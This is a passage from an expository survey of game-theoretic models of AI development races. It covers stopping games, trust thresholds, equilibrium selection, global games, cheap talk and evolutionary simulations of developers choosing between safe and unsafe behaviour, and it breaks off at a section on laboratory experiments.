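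The ceiling is still later than either firm would like. When both firms advance, profits grow at a rate of only 0.25, so the firms would do best to stop together when the hazard rate reaches 0.25, after about 1.3 years. The race has a 19 percent chance of ending in disaster by then, and a 44 percent chance by the ceiling. But if one firm stopped at 1.3 years, its rival would carry on for another year. During that year the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and seeing each other clearly does not help them stop sooner.

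### Why reversible pauses keep the race alive

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms also see each other's moves immediately, yet racing remains an equilibrium at intermediate hazard rates, mainly because a firm can resume after a pause.

If a firm stops for good, its rival has only its own decision left to make, and past the ceiling there is only one best choice. A pause isn't final, so the rival has to guess what the firm will do next, and the backward argument has no last move to start from. A rival that expects the race to resume may do best to keep racing, and a firm that expects this may have no reason to pause.

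Fudenberg and Koh note at the end of *Racing to Ruin* that threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the ceiling, but could also make firms stop before it. In the example, a firm that stopped at 1.3 years could threaten to restart if its rival went on. Most real pauses are reversible, since a laboratory that stops training new systems keeps its staff and computers. The model with two equilibria therefore fits real pauses better than the guarantee of a ceiling does.

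### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. News of the stop arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until news arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped.

To isolate the effect of the delay, they assume a constant hazard rate λ that is greater than α. Each firm would then stop immediately if it knew that the other was stopping too. Suppose instead that a firm expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop. With a discount rate of r, each unit of the firm's current profit is worth

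- 1/(r + λ − α + β) if both race forever (the race value)
- (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) if the firm stops now (the stop value)

A firm that stops gives up its own growth at once. Until its rival hears the news, the rival's progress keeps eating into its profits and the danger continues. Once the rival hears and stops too, the danger ends, and each remaining unit of profit is worth 1/r. Setting the two values equal gives the detection rate at which the firm is indifferent:

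ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β)

In the paper's example, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. The race value is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The stop value would be 0.74 if the news never arrived and 10 if it arrived immediately. The two values are equal when ω is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means the news takes an average of 15 units of time to arrive.

That delay is long, because a race with a hazard rate of 1 lasts an average of only one unit of time before disaster. At the threshold, the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster does. A firm would accept those odds because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. If the hazard rate were lower, the news would have to arrive sooner. At a rate of 0.6, ω̄ would be 1/7. Impatience also raises the threshold, because a firm that discounts the future heavily values later safety less.

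Below ω̄, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. But both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, since neither wants to race alone when it knows its rival has stopped. A delay in observing a rival's choice therefore brings back the stag hunt that immediate observation had removed.

Above the ceiling ω̄, no equilibrium lets the race go on forever, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first. At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm that stops first gets 3.24, while a firm that keeps racing until it learns its rival has stopped gets 5.45. Both firms may therefore hold out for a while, as in a game of chicken. At a detection rate of 5, the values are 8.03 and 9.11, so there is less to gain from holding out. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the expected delay beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average time the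 news takes to arrive.

### How much trust a stop requires

A firm may also doubt whether its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise "crazy", meaning it races whatever happens. A crazy firm could represent a developer that dismisses the danger. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, p/(1 − p), which equal 1 when p is one half.

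Two rational firms can stop together on a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. The table gives the value of each option and of its alternative at a detection rate of 0.5.

| Course of action | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the expected date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Keep racing on that date until the news arrives | 5.45 | 1.18 |
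| Stop first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Race forever, with no stop expected | 1.18 | 1.18 |

A firm that is due to stop at the same time as its rival may want to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. Waiting lowers the firm's payoff by 4.55 if the rival is rational, because the race continues needlessly until the news arrives, and raises it by 0.44 if the rival never stops. Stopping on the expected date is therefore best if p × 4.55 is at least (1 − p) × 0.44, where p is the probability that the rival is rational. This requires p to be at least about 9 percent, or odds of at least 0.096.

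Compared with racing forever, a firm that stops first gains 2.07 if its rival is rational and loses 0.44 if its rival never stops. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.211, or a probability of about 17 percent.

Let R be the race value, S the stop value, S₀ the value of stopping beside a rival that never stops, and W the value of waiting for proof beside a rational rival that has stopped. The two thresholds are then

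- (R − S₀)/(1/r − W) for stopping together
- (R − S₀)/(S − R) for stopping first

The numerator is the same because a player loses the same amount either way if it stops and its rival does not. W is (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω).

Here, stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, so the thresholds divide trust into three zones, measured by the odds that a rival is rational rather than crazy. Below 0.096, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because a rational firm would rather wait for proof even on a date when it expected a rational rival to stop. Between 0.096 and 0.211, there are equilibria in which rational firms stop together and others in which they race forever. Above 0.211, racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium, since either firm would gain by stopping first. Two rational firms may still hold out against each other, but the chance that they do so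 forever is at most (0.211/odds)². This limit is about 4 percent if each firm thinks the other equally likely to be rational or crazy, but 49 percent at odds of 0.3, so trust slightly above the threshold gives little protection.

These thresholds are low because the race in the example is so deadly. At a detection rate of 0.25, both outcomes are equilibria when the probability that the rival is rational is between 7 and 30 percent. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, that range would be 34 to 63 percent. Stopping requires more trust when the technology is less dangerous, because a firm that stops alone gives up more and a joint stop saves less.

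Trust helps only if the rival is trustworthy. If one firm is irrational, it races until disaster strikes, whatever the other firm does. If each firm independently has an even chance of being rational, both are rational only a quarter of the time, and disaster is certain in the remaining cases.

### Why faster news can prevent a joint stop

Faster detection makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which can defeat a plan to stop together.

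The paper illustrates this with odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, or a probability of about 8 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, each course of action has the following average payoff.

| Detection rate | Stop together | Wait for proof instead | Stop first | Race forever | Possible outcomes for rational firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Stopping together, or racing forever |
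| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Only racing forever |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One stops first and the other follows, or a long contest over who stops |

At a detection rate of 0.3, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped must keep racing for another 3.3 units of time on average, if disaster does not strike first. That is too dangerous, so it stops on the expected date. At a rate of 1, proof would come soon enough to make waiting worthwhile, but both firms then wait, so neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping together is no longer an equilibrium once the detection rate passes about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79. Between those rates, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.

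At detection rates above 1.79, the joint stop does not return, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is still better than stopping on an expected date. One firm has to stop first, without that proof. Fudenberg and Koh's limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still 90 percent at a detection rate of 2, and it falls only to 30 percent with immediate detection.

At such low odds, both firms are rational in fewer than one race in a hundred, so the overall chance of disaster hardly changes. The same thing can happen with more trust if the race is less deadly. With a hazard rate of 0.6 and a 37.5 percent chance that the rival is rational, the formulas imply that a joint stop fails at a detection rate of 0.31 and stopping first becomes worthwhile at 0.51.

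### Hidden progress before release

Besides watching for a rival that stops, firms may need to know whether a rival that claims to be pacing has secretly sped up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop each system internally for a fixed time L before deploying it. Until deployment, the system earns nothing, creates no danger, and stays hidden from the rival.

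Suppose both firms have been pacing at speed g, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices after a lag L, by which time the racing firm has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it can never close the gap. Let B(L) be the value of this deviation and P the value of permanent pacing. B(L) rises with L because the rival paces for longer before it responds. The longest lag compatible with pacing is L*, where B(L*) = P.

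Take the earlier values, in which α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, and suppose the hazard rate jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier crosses the safety threshold. P is then 0.4, and

B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, the deviation is worth 0.345, which is too little to justify it. Its value reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61, a little over half the average time before an open race ends in disaster. After a lag that long, the secret racer has a lead that makes its profits 36 percent higher than they would be against an equally advanced rival.

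Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. The longest lag it can survive, L*, is only 0.09 at a hazard rate of 0.6 but about 1.5 at 0.99. Below the lower cutoff, 0.5 here, pacing cannot survive even a very short lag. At or above the upper cutoff of 1, it can survive any lag, because a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never responded. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is very high, because Fudenberg and Koh require only a Nash equilibrium here.

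Earlier disclosure of secret progress can only help the firms to keep pacing, because it reduces the gain from breaking an agreement. But in the model with doubtful rivals, faster news of a rival's stop could destroy a joint stop, because it reduces what a firm loses by delaying its own. The effect of an outside evaluator with access to unreleased systems may therefore depend on what it reports as well as how quickly.

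### Knowing how capable the rival is

Rivals may also be unsure how far along the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this uncertainty by extending Armstrong and colleagues' model to races that involve luck. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score (capability minus safety level) is more likely to win, whereas in the original model it was certain to. How much a given lead helps depends on a number m, called decisiveness. If a state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50.

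Information about capabilities can weaken or strengthen the incentive to cut corners on safety. If two states learn that they are far apart, the leader can take more precautions with less risk of losing its lead, and the laggard gains little by cutting corners. If they learn that they are close, a small cut in safety could decide the race.

The danger of discovering a close race is greatest when the higher score always wins, as in the original model. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 3 and the enmity between the states is 0.9. If each state knows only its own capability, its safety level is its capability divided by 1.9, up to complete safety, and the average probability of disaster is 13 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, as before, and the average probability of disaster rises to 27 percent. The probability is higher with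 public information because the winner then takes large risks whenever the two states are close, even if both are strong, whereas with private information it does so only when both are weak, which happens less often.

If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the probabilities are 82 percent with private information and 81 percent with public information. Knowing the exact gap makes little difference because the states are always close in capability and nearly always take large risks.

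When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting corners, and those in a close race quickly restore their safety levels. Public information then becomes safer than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, in which the switch occurs when m is about 6. States that do not know their own capability never face more risk than states that know only their own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell how much it would gain by cutting corners.

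Each of these situations has only one equilibrium, so information changes how much risk the states take but does not help them choose between a cautious and a reckless outcome, as it could in a stag hunt.

The history of the atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could finish, and it spent far more money on finishing quickly. But wartime secrecy could also explain much of this change.

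Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare four cases by the size of the gap between the rivals and whether it was public. They count the space race after Sputnik as a risky race between states that knew they were close. South Africa's secret nuclear programme provoked no race. States that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have mostly accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The race for intercontinental missiles is an example of secrecy hiding a large gap between rivals. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This supports the idea that a mistaken fear of being behind can start a race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth.

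## Which equilibrium is played, and how expectations decide it

When a race has both a cautious and a reckless equilibrium, which one the racers reach depends on what they expect of each other. In the original example, a lone reckless racer wins 80 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if neither racer is reckless, 12 percent if one is, and 15 percent if both are. Both equilibria exist in this example when D/V is between 3 and 10. Economists have several theories of how players form their expectations, and many of these theories predict recklessness in the lower part of that range.

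### How sure a racer has to be

Let b be the probability that a racer gives to its rival being cautious. Rushing raises the racer's expected prize by 0.3V whatever the rival does. Caution removes 10 percentage points of risk if the rival is cautious and 3 points if it is reckless, so caution is the better choice when

(0.03 + 0.07b)·D ≥ 0.3V

The belief threshold is the lowest b that satisfies this condition:

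b* = [0.3/(D/V) − 0.03]/0.07

If the prize is 100 and the damage is 500, a racer loses 20 by rushing when its rival is cautious and 15 by being cautious when its rival is reckless. It should therefore be cautious if it thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious is at least 15/35, or about 43 percent. If the damage is 400, the losses are 10 and 18, and the threshold is 64 percent.

| D/V | Belief threshold | Advantage of joint caution over joint recklessness, with a prize of 100 |
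|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 39 |
| 4 | 64% | 52 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 60 |
| 5 | 43% | 65 |
| 7 | 18% | 91 |
| 10 | 0% | 130 |

The threshold falls steeply at the lower end of the band. A racer that thinks its rival is 55 percent likely to be cautious should be cautious at a ratio of 5 but reckless at a ratio of 4. Two governments that are equally confident the other will be cautious could therefore act differently because they disagree modestly about the danger.

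### The better equilibrium and the less risky one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), used two criteria to choose between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more in it than in the other. Joint caution is payoff-dominant throughout the band. When the players are identical, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. Joint recklessness is therefore risk-dominant whenever the belief threshold is above 50 percent.

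At even odds, caution removes on average half of the total risk that two reckless racers add. The two criteria therefore part company below

D/V = (2q − 1)/(p2 − p0) = 0.6/0.13 ≈ 4.6

Between 3 and 4.6, both racers prefer joint caution, but recklessness is risk-dominant. The formula for the 4.6 cutoff does not include p1, the risk from a single reckless racer, so the cutoff is easier to estimate than the upper end of the band. If two reckless racers created a risk of 13 percent instead of 15, the upper end would jump from 10 to 30, but the risk-dominance cutoff would rise only to about 5.5. A risk-dominance cutoff also exists when the band has no upper end. In the numerical example of RAND's model, joint baseline is an equilibrium once the cost of acceleration passes 30, but risk-dominant only once it passes 60.

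For racers with different stakes, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both, but the damage is 400 to one and 700 to the other. By deviating alone from joint caution, the first would lose 10 and the second 40, a product of 400. By deviating alone from joint recklessness, they would lose 18 and 9, a product of 162. Joint caution is therefore risk-dominant, although the first racer would rush if it thought its rival equally likely to be cautious or reckless. Those odds are too pessimistic because the rival has so little to lose by being cautious.

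Harsanyi and Selten derived the even odds by assuming that an outside observer doesn't know how confident each player is that the other will be cautious. As Carlsson and van Damme (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, the observer treats every level of confidence from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. At a ratio of 4, a racer needs 64 percent confidence to be cautious, so the observer predicts caution with a probability of 36 percent. A racer that adopts this prediction about its rival is well below the 64 percent threshold, so it rushes. At a ratio of 5, the threshold is 43 percent and the prediction is 57 percent, so the racer is cautious.

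The case for the payoff-dominant equilibrium is that players would agree on it if they could talk, and they can work this out without talking. Carlsson and van Damme find this unconvincing because it assumes that players reason as a group. They ask whether you would accept a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet but loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both gain if you both accept, but you would need to be 90 percent sure that the stranger would accept. Harsanyi and Selten still ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance when the two conflict, though they admitted that the ranking was hard to justify. Their full theory therefore selects caution throughout the band.

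With more than two players, even theories based only on risk can select different equilibria. Suppose five developers benefit from caution only if all five are cautious, and each can get a smaller, certain payoff by being reckless. A rule proposed by Werner Güth selects caution if the certain payoff is less than 50 percent of the payoff from joint caution. The threshold is about 28 percent under Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance and 20 percent under the approach Carlsson and van Damme prefer.

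### How slight doubts leave a single cutoff

That approach, called global games, replaces the assumption of even odds with one about what the players know. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993), each player observes the payoffs with a small private error, so neither can be sure which game they are playing or which game the other thinks they are playing.

Suppose each racer estimates D/V with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and initially considers every ratio equally likely. A racer is cautious if its estimate is above 10 and reckless if its estimate is below 3, whatever it expects its rival to do. The rest of the argument starts from these two extremes and moves toward the estimates between them.

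A racer with an estimate of 9 will be cautious if it sees at least about a 5 percent chance that its rival is cautious. It thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the rival's estimate is above 10, which would make the rival cautious, so it is cautious too. The boundary for this step is about 8.8. Once both racers understand that every estimate above 8.8 leads to caution, the same calculation lowers the boundary to about 8, then to 7.2, and so on.

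The lower boundary moves up in the same way. A racer whose estimate is just above 3 would be cautious only if it were almost certain that its rival would be too. But it thinks there is nearly an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 3, so it rushes. The boundary rises from 3 to about 3.5, then to 3.8 and 4.0.

The two boundaries meet at about 4.5, and as the errors shrink, the meeting point approaches 4.6, the risk-dominance cutoff. A racer whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it thinks the rival is as likely to be cautious as not. A racer with that belief is indifferent only at 4.6. Harsanyi and Selten had to assume this belief, but here it follows from the errors in the racers' information.

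If the true ratio is 4 and the errors are tiny, both racers rush, even though both know that joint caution is better for both and would be stable if each could count on the other. Each worries about a rival with a slightly lower estimate, who worries about a rival with a lower one still, and so on down to a racer that would rush whatever anyone else did. This chain affects what both racers do even when both are certain that the ratio is not that low.

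Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that players need not go through this reasoning to reach the result. When many identical players choose between two actions, each can treat every possible proportion of cooperators among the others as equally likely. In the example of five racers who each cause a catastrophe with a probability of 30 percent, each racer averages the value of caution over zero to four reckless rivals. A racer then chooses caution if the damage is more than about 6.01 times the gain from speed. The damage in the earlier example was exactly 6 times the gain, just below this threshold, so the method predicts recklessness.

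The argument requires that the racers consider both extremes possible, and this requirement can fail in a technology race. If one reckless racer is enough to create the full danger, the band has no upper end, so the argument has no upper boundary to lower. The lower boundary still rises, to 6 if the full risk is 10 percent. Recklessness is then certain below 6, but both outcomes remain possible above it. Private doubt can therefore eliminate the cautious equilibrium in such a race, but not the reckless one.

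### When the danger is public

A second requirement is that the racers rely mainly on private information. Well-informed developers have much of their information in common, including published test results, accident reports and expert surveys. Morris and Shin study the effect of such public information in an investment game. Each of two players gets 0 by not investing, θ if both invest, and θ − 1 by investing alone. When θ is between 0 and 1, both investing and both abstaining are equilibria. If the players have only private information, each invests when its estimate of θ is above 1/2.

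Both players may also see the same public estimate of θ. If the public error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if the private error's is below about 0.035, or a third as large. If the public error shrinks to 0.01, the private error has to be about 28 times smaller than the public error. Better public information therefore brings back the two equilibria, unless private information improves much faster.

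Open disagreement about the danger is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a global game describes the race between a few AI developers. The model needs developers to disagree, and they do so widely, but they also do so openly. Two chief executives who know each other's estimates and still differ are in a different position from Morris and Shin's players, who treat a difference between their estimates as measurement error. If each developer simply has its own view of the danger and the other knows it, the race is between unequal racers, and both equilibria may survive.

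Public information also affects decisions more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose the public error is 0.1 and the private error is 0.02. To judge θ, a player should give the public figure only a twenty-fifth of the weight it gives its private figure. But when both figures are close to 1/2, Morris and Shin's formula implies that a change in the public figure affects the decision to invest about 1.4 times as much as an equal change in the private one. This is because each player knows that the other has seen the public figure too, and uses it to predict what the other will do.

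The same logic can explain why companies pay more per viewer to advertise during the Super Bowl. Morris and Shin cite research by Michael Chwe, who found that the companies paying this premium sell products that people prefer to use when others do too, such as computers that are compatible with their friends'. Each viewer knows that millions of others have seen the advertisement.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two developers each receive a confidential and nearly exact report that D/V is 4. Each understands the danger, but neither knows what the other has read, so by the global-games argument both rush. If the same report is published and both accept it, neither has to worry that the other has seen a lower figure, and joint caution becomes an equilibrium again.

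Joint recklessness also remains an equilibrium, however, and publication does not always help. At a ratio of 8, private reports would make both developers cautious, whereas common knowledge would leave recklessness possible. A public warning is therefore most valuable in the lower part of the band, where private reports lead to the wrong result. Even there, the warning only makes caution possible, and each developer still needs a reason to expect caution from the other.

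### A small chance of a rival that always arms

In a global game, the racers are unsure about a danger they share. They may instead be unsure about each other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two governments that simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each gets 0 if neither builds. A government that builds incurs a cost c, known only to itself, which may be political or moral as well as financial. It gains μ if it alone builds. A government loses d if only the other builds.

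A government whose cost is below μ builds regardless of what it expects the other to do. One whose cost is between μ and d is in a stag hunt, since it prefers to do whatever the other does. If μ is 0.4, d is 10, and each government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, only 5 percent of governments would always build.

If a government thinks its rival will build with probability p, it builds when its cost is below

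(1 − p)μ + p·d

With p at 5 percent, this limit is 0.88, so governments with costs between 0.4 and 0.88 also build, as a precaution against the 5 percent chance that the other builds. That raises the probability to 11 percent, which raises the limit to about 1.46 and the probability to 18 percent. In the next steps the probability rises to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, and then to 100. In the only equilibrium, every government builds. Yet both would be better off if neither built, and in nine cases out of ten both would have held back if each had been sure the other would.

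This contagion reaches everyone if, at every cost level c, the chance that a government's cost is below c is at least c/d. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. When it holds, the contagion reaches everyone even if only one government in a million always builds. The condition fails if too few governments have fairly low costs. If the other 95 percent in the example all had costs between 5 and 8, none of them would be below 0.88, and the contagion would stop at the first step.

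The contagion in Baliga and Sjöström's model therefore requires governments to be very unsure how strongly their rivals are tempted. Small, evenly shared doubts about similar governments would not be enough, and the contagion cannot occur if one government's cost is common knowledge. The leaders of a few AI companies may be easier to judge than the governments in the model, since they have published their views and have long records. But a developer's true stakes also depend on its finances and private test results, which its rivals cannot see.

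A later paper, *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009), gives conditions under which there is only one equilibrium, whether the players' motives are independent or closely related. It also extends the argument to the game of chicken.

### What talk can restore

Game theorists call a treaty that nobody can enforce cheap talk, because breaking it carries no penalty. Such talk seems useless in a stag hunt because, as Robert Aumann argued in 1990, each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of its own plans, and so would promise cooperation either way. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk does work, because some players care more about knowing what their rival will do than about keeping that rival peaceful.

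Before deciding, each government sends a conciliatory or an aggressive message. Governments with the lowest costs, which intend to build, send the conciliatory message to lull the other side. Those with high costs send it sincerely. Governments with moderately low costs send the aggressive one. What follows depends on the pair of messages:

- If both are aggressive, neither government builds, because each now knows that the other is tough but not determined to build.
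- If one is aggressive and the other conciliatory, both build.
- If both are conciliatory, sincere governments do not build and insincere ones do.

An aggressive message provokes more rivals into building, but it makes their response certain. Moderately tough governments value that certainty most, so they send the aggressive message and reveal themselves. This interrupts the contagion, because after two conciliatory messages a sincere government no longer has to fear a rival only slightly tougher than itself.

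In the example where 5 percent of governments always build, the equilibrium conditions imply that neither government builds in 44 percent of cases when the two can talk, and in none when they cannot. The figure rises to 65 percent if only 1 percent always build, and to 86 percent if 0.1 percent do. The conciliatory message is still weak evidence, because with 5 percent always building, a government that hears it faces a 23 percent chance that the sender will build.

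Public statements by AI executives that they would slow down if everyone did are cheap talk in this sense, because a developer hoping to overtake a cautious rival would say the same. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with two naval negotiations. Britain sincerely sought to avoid a battleship race with Germany before the First World War, and Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. These cases show that some conciliatory governments are sincere and others are not, but they do not test whether governments follow the equilibrium, which is intricate. Another equilibrium always exists in which everyone ignores the messages and builds.

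### Fear as well as temptation

The payoff from being cautious alone affects whether players stay cautious when they doubt that others will. It does not affect whether joint caution is an equilibrium, because nobody is cautious alone in that equilibrium. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) use this difference in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* to examine when weapons deter war.

In the 2008 working-paper version, two groups decide in each period whether to keep the peace or attack. Peace continues until somebody attacks. Let P be the value of permanent peace, F the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival, W the payoff when both attack, and S the payoff from suffering a surprise attack. If the groups know all the payoffs, peace is an equilibrium as long as F is no greater than P. If each has a slightly different estimate of the benefits of peace, equal groups can sustain it only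 when

F + (W − S) < P

The added term, W − S, is what a group saves by attacking when it expects to be attacked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this the preemptive motive, and distinguish it from the predatory motive to attack a peaceful rival. In their model, more destructive weapons always weaken the predatory motive, because they make war worse even for the side that starts it, but they may strengthen the preemptive motive. In the illustrative figures below, permanent peace is worth 100.

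| Weapons | F | W | S | F + W − S | Peace survives slight doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 | 40 | 35 | 95 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 80 | 30 | 5 | 105 | No |
| Extremely destructive | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

Moderately destructive weapons end the peace because they make a surprise attack much worse for the victim, while extremely destructive ones restore it because striking first no longer helps. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could reconcile two common opinions, that nuclear weapons kept the Cold War from becoming open war and that semi-automatic rifles fuel civil wars in Africa.

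In the original race, a rise in the catastrophe damage alone makes rushing less attractive against either kind of rival. The mixed effect appears when a technology makes both defeat and catastrophe worse. Suppose a more powerful system raises the damage from 500 to 800 and the prize from 100 to 200. Joint caution is still an equilibrium, and a racer who broke it alone would still be 20 worse off. But a racer who stays cautious beside a reckless rival is now 36 worse off than if they rushed, up from 15. D/V has fallen from 5 to 4, and recklessness has become risk-dominant.

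In the working paper, unequal strength can help keep the peace. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so each has less reason to attack preemptively. The weaker group must still be strong enough that the stronger one is not tempted to attack. If the payoffs are known exactly, however, inequality only makes peace harder to sustain, because it makes attacking more tempting for the stronger group.

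War is still an equilibrium under slight doubt, even when peace passes the test, because a group that expects an attack always does better to attack, however valuable peace would be. The test therefore shows only whether peace is possible.

### Mistakes and imitation over many rounds

The theories so far concern players who reason about each other. In two 1993 papers, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions* by H. Peyton Young, players instead mostly respond to what others have recently done and occasionally make mistakes. Over a very long time, the population moves back and forth between the two equilibria. If mistakes are rare, it spends almost all of that time in the equilibrium that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave. In a game with two players and two choices, this is the risk-dominant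 equilibrium.

Suppose ten racers play the original game against one another in pairs at a ratio of 4, each choosing its best response to what the other nine did in the last round. If all are cautious, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to turn the rest reckless, whereas it takes seven to turn the rest cautious if all are reckless. With a mistake rate of 1 percent, the switch to recklessness is more than a million times as likely as the switch to caution.

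Even the first event would happen only about once in 500,000 rounds. A population that began with caution would therefore stay cautious for longer than any technology race could last. In the short run, past play determines the equilibrium, so the long-run result has little bearing on a race that a handful of companies run once.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI. It simulates a population of 100 developers that compete in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones, with some errors. A race takes W rounds at normal speed. Being safe lowers a developer's payoff in every round. An unsafe developer avoids this loss and moves s times as fast, but loses everything with probability p_r if it is unsafe throughout. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it.

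When the prize is near and outweighs everything earned along the way, two conditions describe the outcome. All developers are better off if all are safe when p_r > 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads through the population only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because unsafe behaviour spreads there although everyone would gain from safety. Above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below 33 percent, developers earn more on average when all of them are unsafe, so regulation would make them worse off.

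The dilemma zone contains two games. If we ignore the small earnings along the way, a safe developer facing a safe rival shares the prize, while an unsafe one would win all of it, and sooner, if it avoided disaster. Being safe is therefore the best response to a safe rival only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent. Between 33 and 67 percent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance that the other will be safe cannot help them. Between 67 and 78 percent, they are in a stag hunt in which unsafe behaviour is risk-dominant. Regulation may have to be permanent in the first range, but it could lapse in the second once everyone was safe.

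When the prize is far off, the earnings in each round matter more than winning it, and safe behaviour spreads at lower levels of risk. With the risk p_r at 60 percent and unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour dominates short races, while safe behaviour takes over in very long ones. Developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move also do well in the long races, but they don't change the two limits in short ones.

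The pattern of contacts between developers matters too. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same model on networks where developers compete with and imitate only their neighbours. Placing developers on a grid, with four neighbours each, changed almost nothing. On networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer over most of the range of risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole population through a few well-connected members.

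In the main version of Han and colleagues' model, a disaster strikes only the unsafe developer and costs it only its winnings. Han and colleagues report that sharing the loss between the developers does not change the results. In a short race, this is because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. A disaster that also destroyed what the developers had before the race would give them more reason to be safe.

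Learning by imitation also requires many races, with a disaster ending only one of them, so the model suits successive product releases better than a single race to superintelligence. Earlier releases may still shape what developers expect in that race. If each release carries little danger, D/V is low and rushing is the best choice. Developers who have watched each other rush through dozens of releases may then expect each other to rush again when D/V reaches 5, even though at that ratio they would need only 43 percent confidence in each other's caution to be cautious themselves.

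## What people do in laboratory versions of the problem

Since about 1990, economists have studied stag hunts by paying people, mostly students, to play them for small sums. Their experiments show how often people reach the better equilibrium, how much the payoffs and the number of players matter, and what helps a group move to it after settling on the worse one. None reproduces a technology race exactly. Most offer no prize for getting ahead, and in those that do include a race, reckless players endanger only themselves.

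### When one careless member spoils the result

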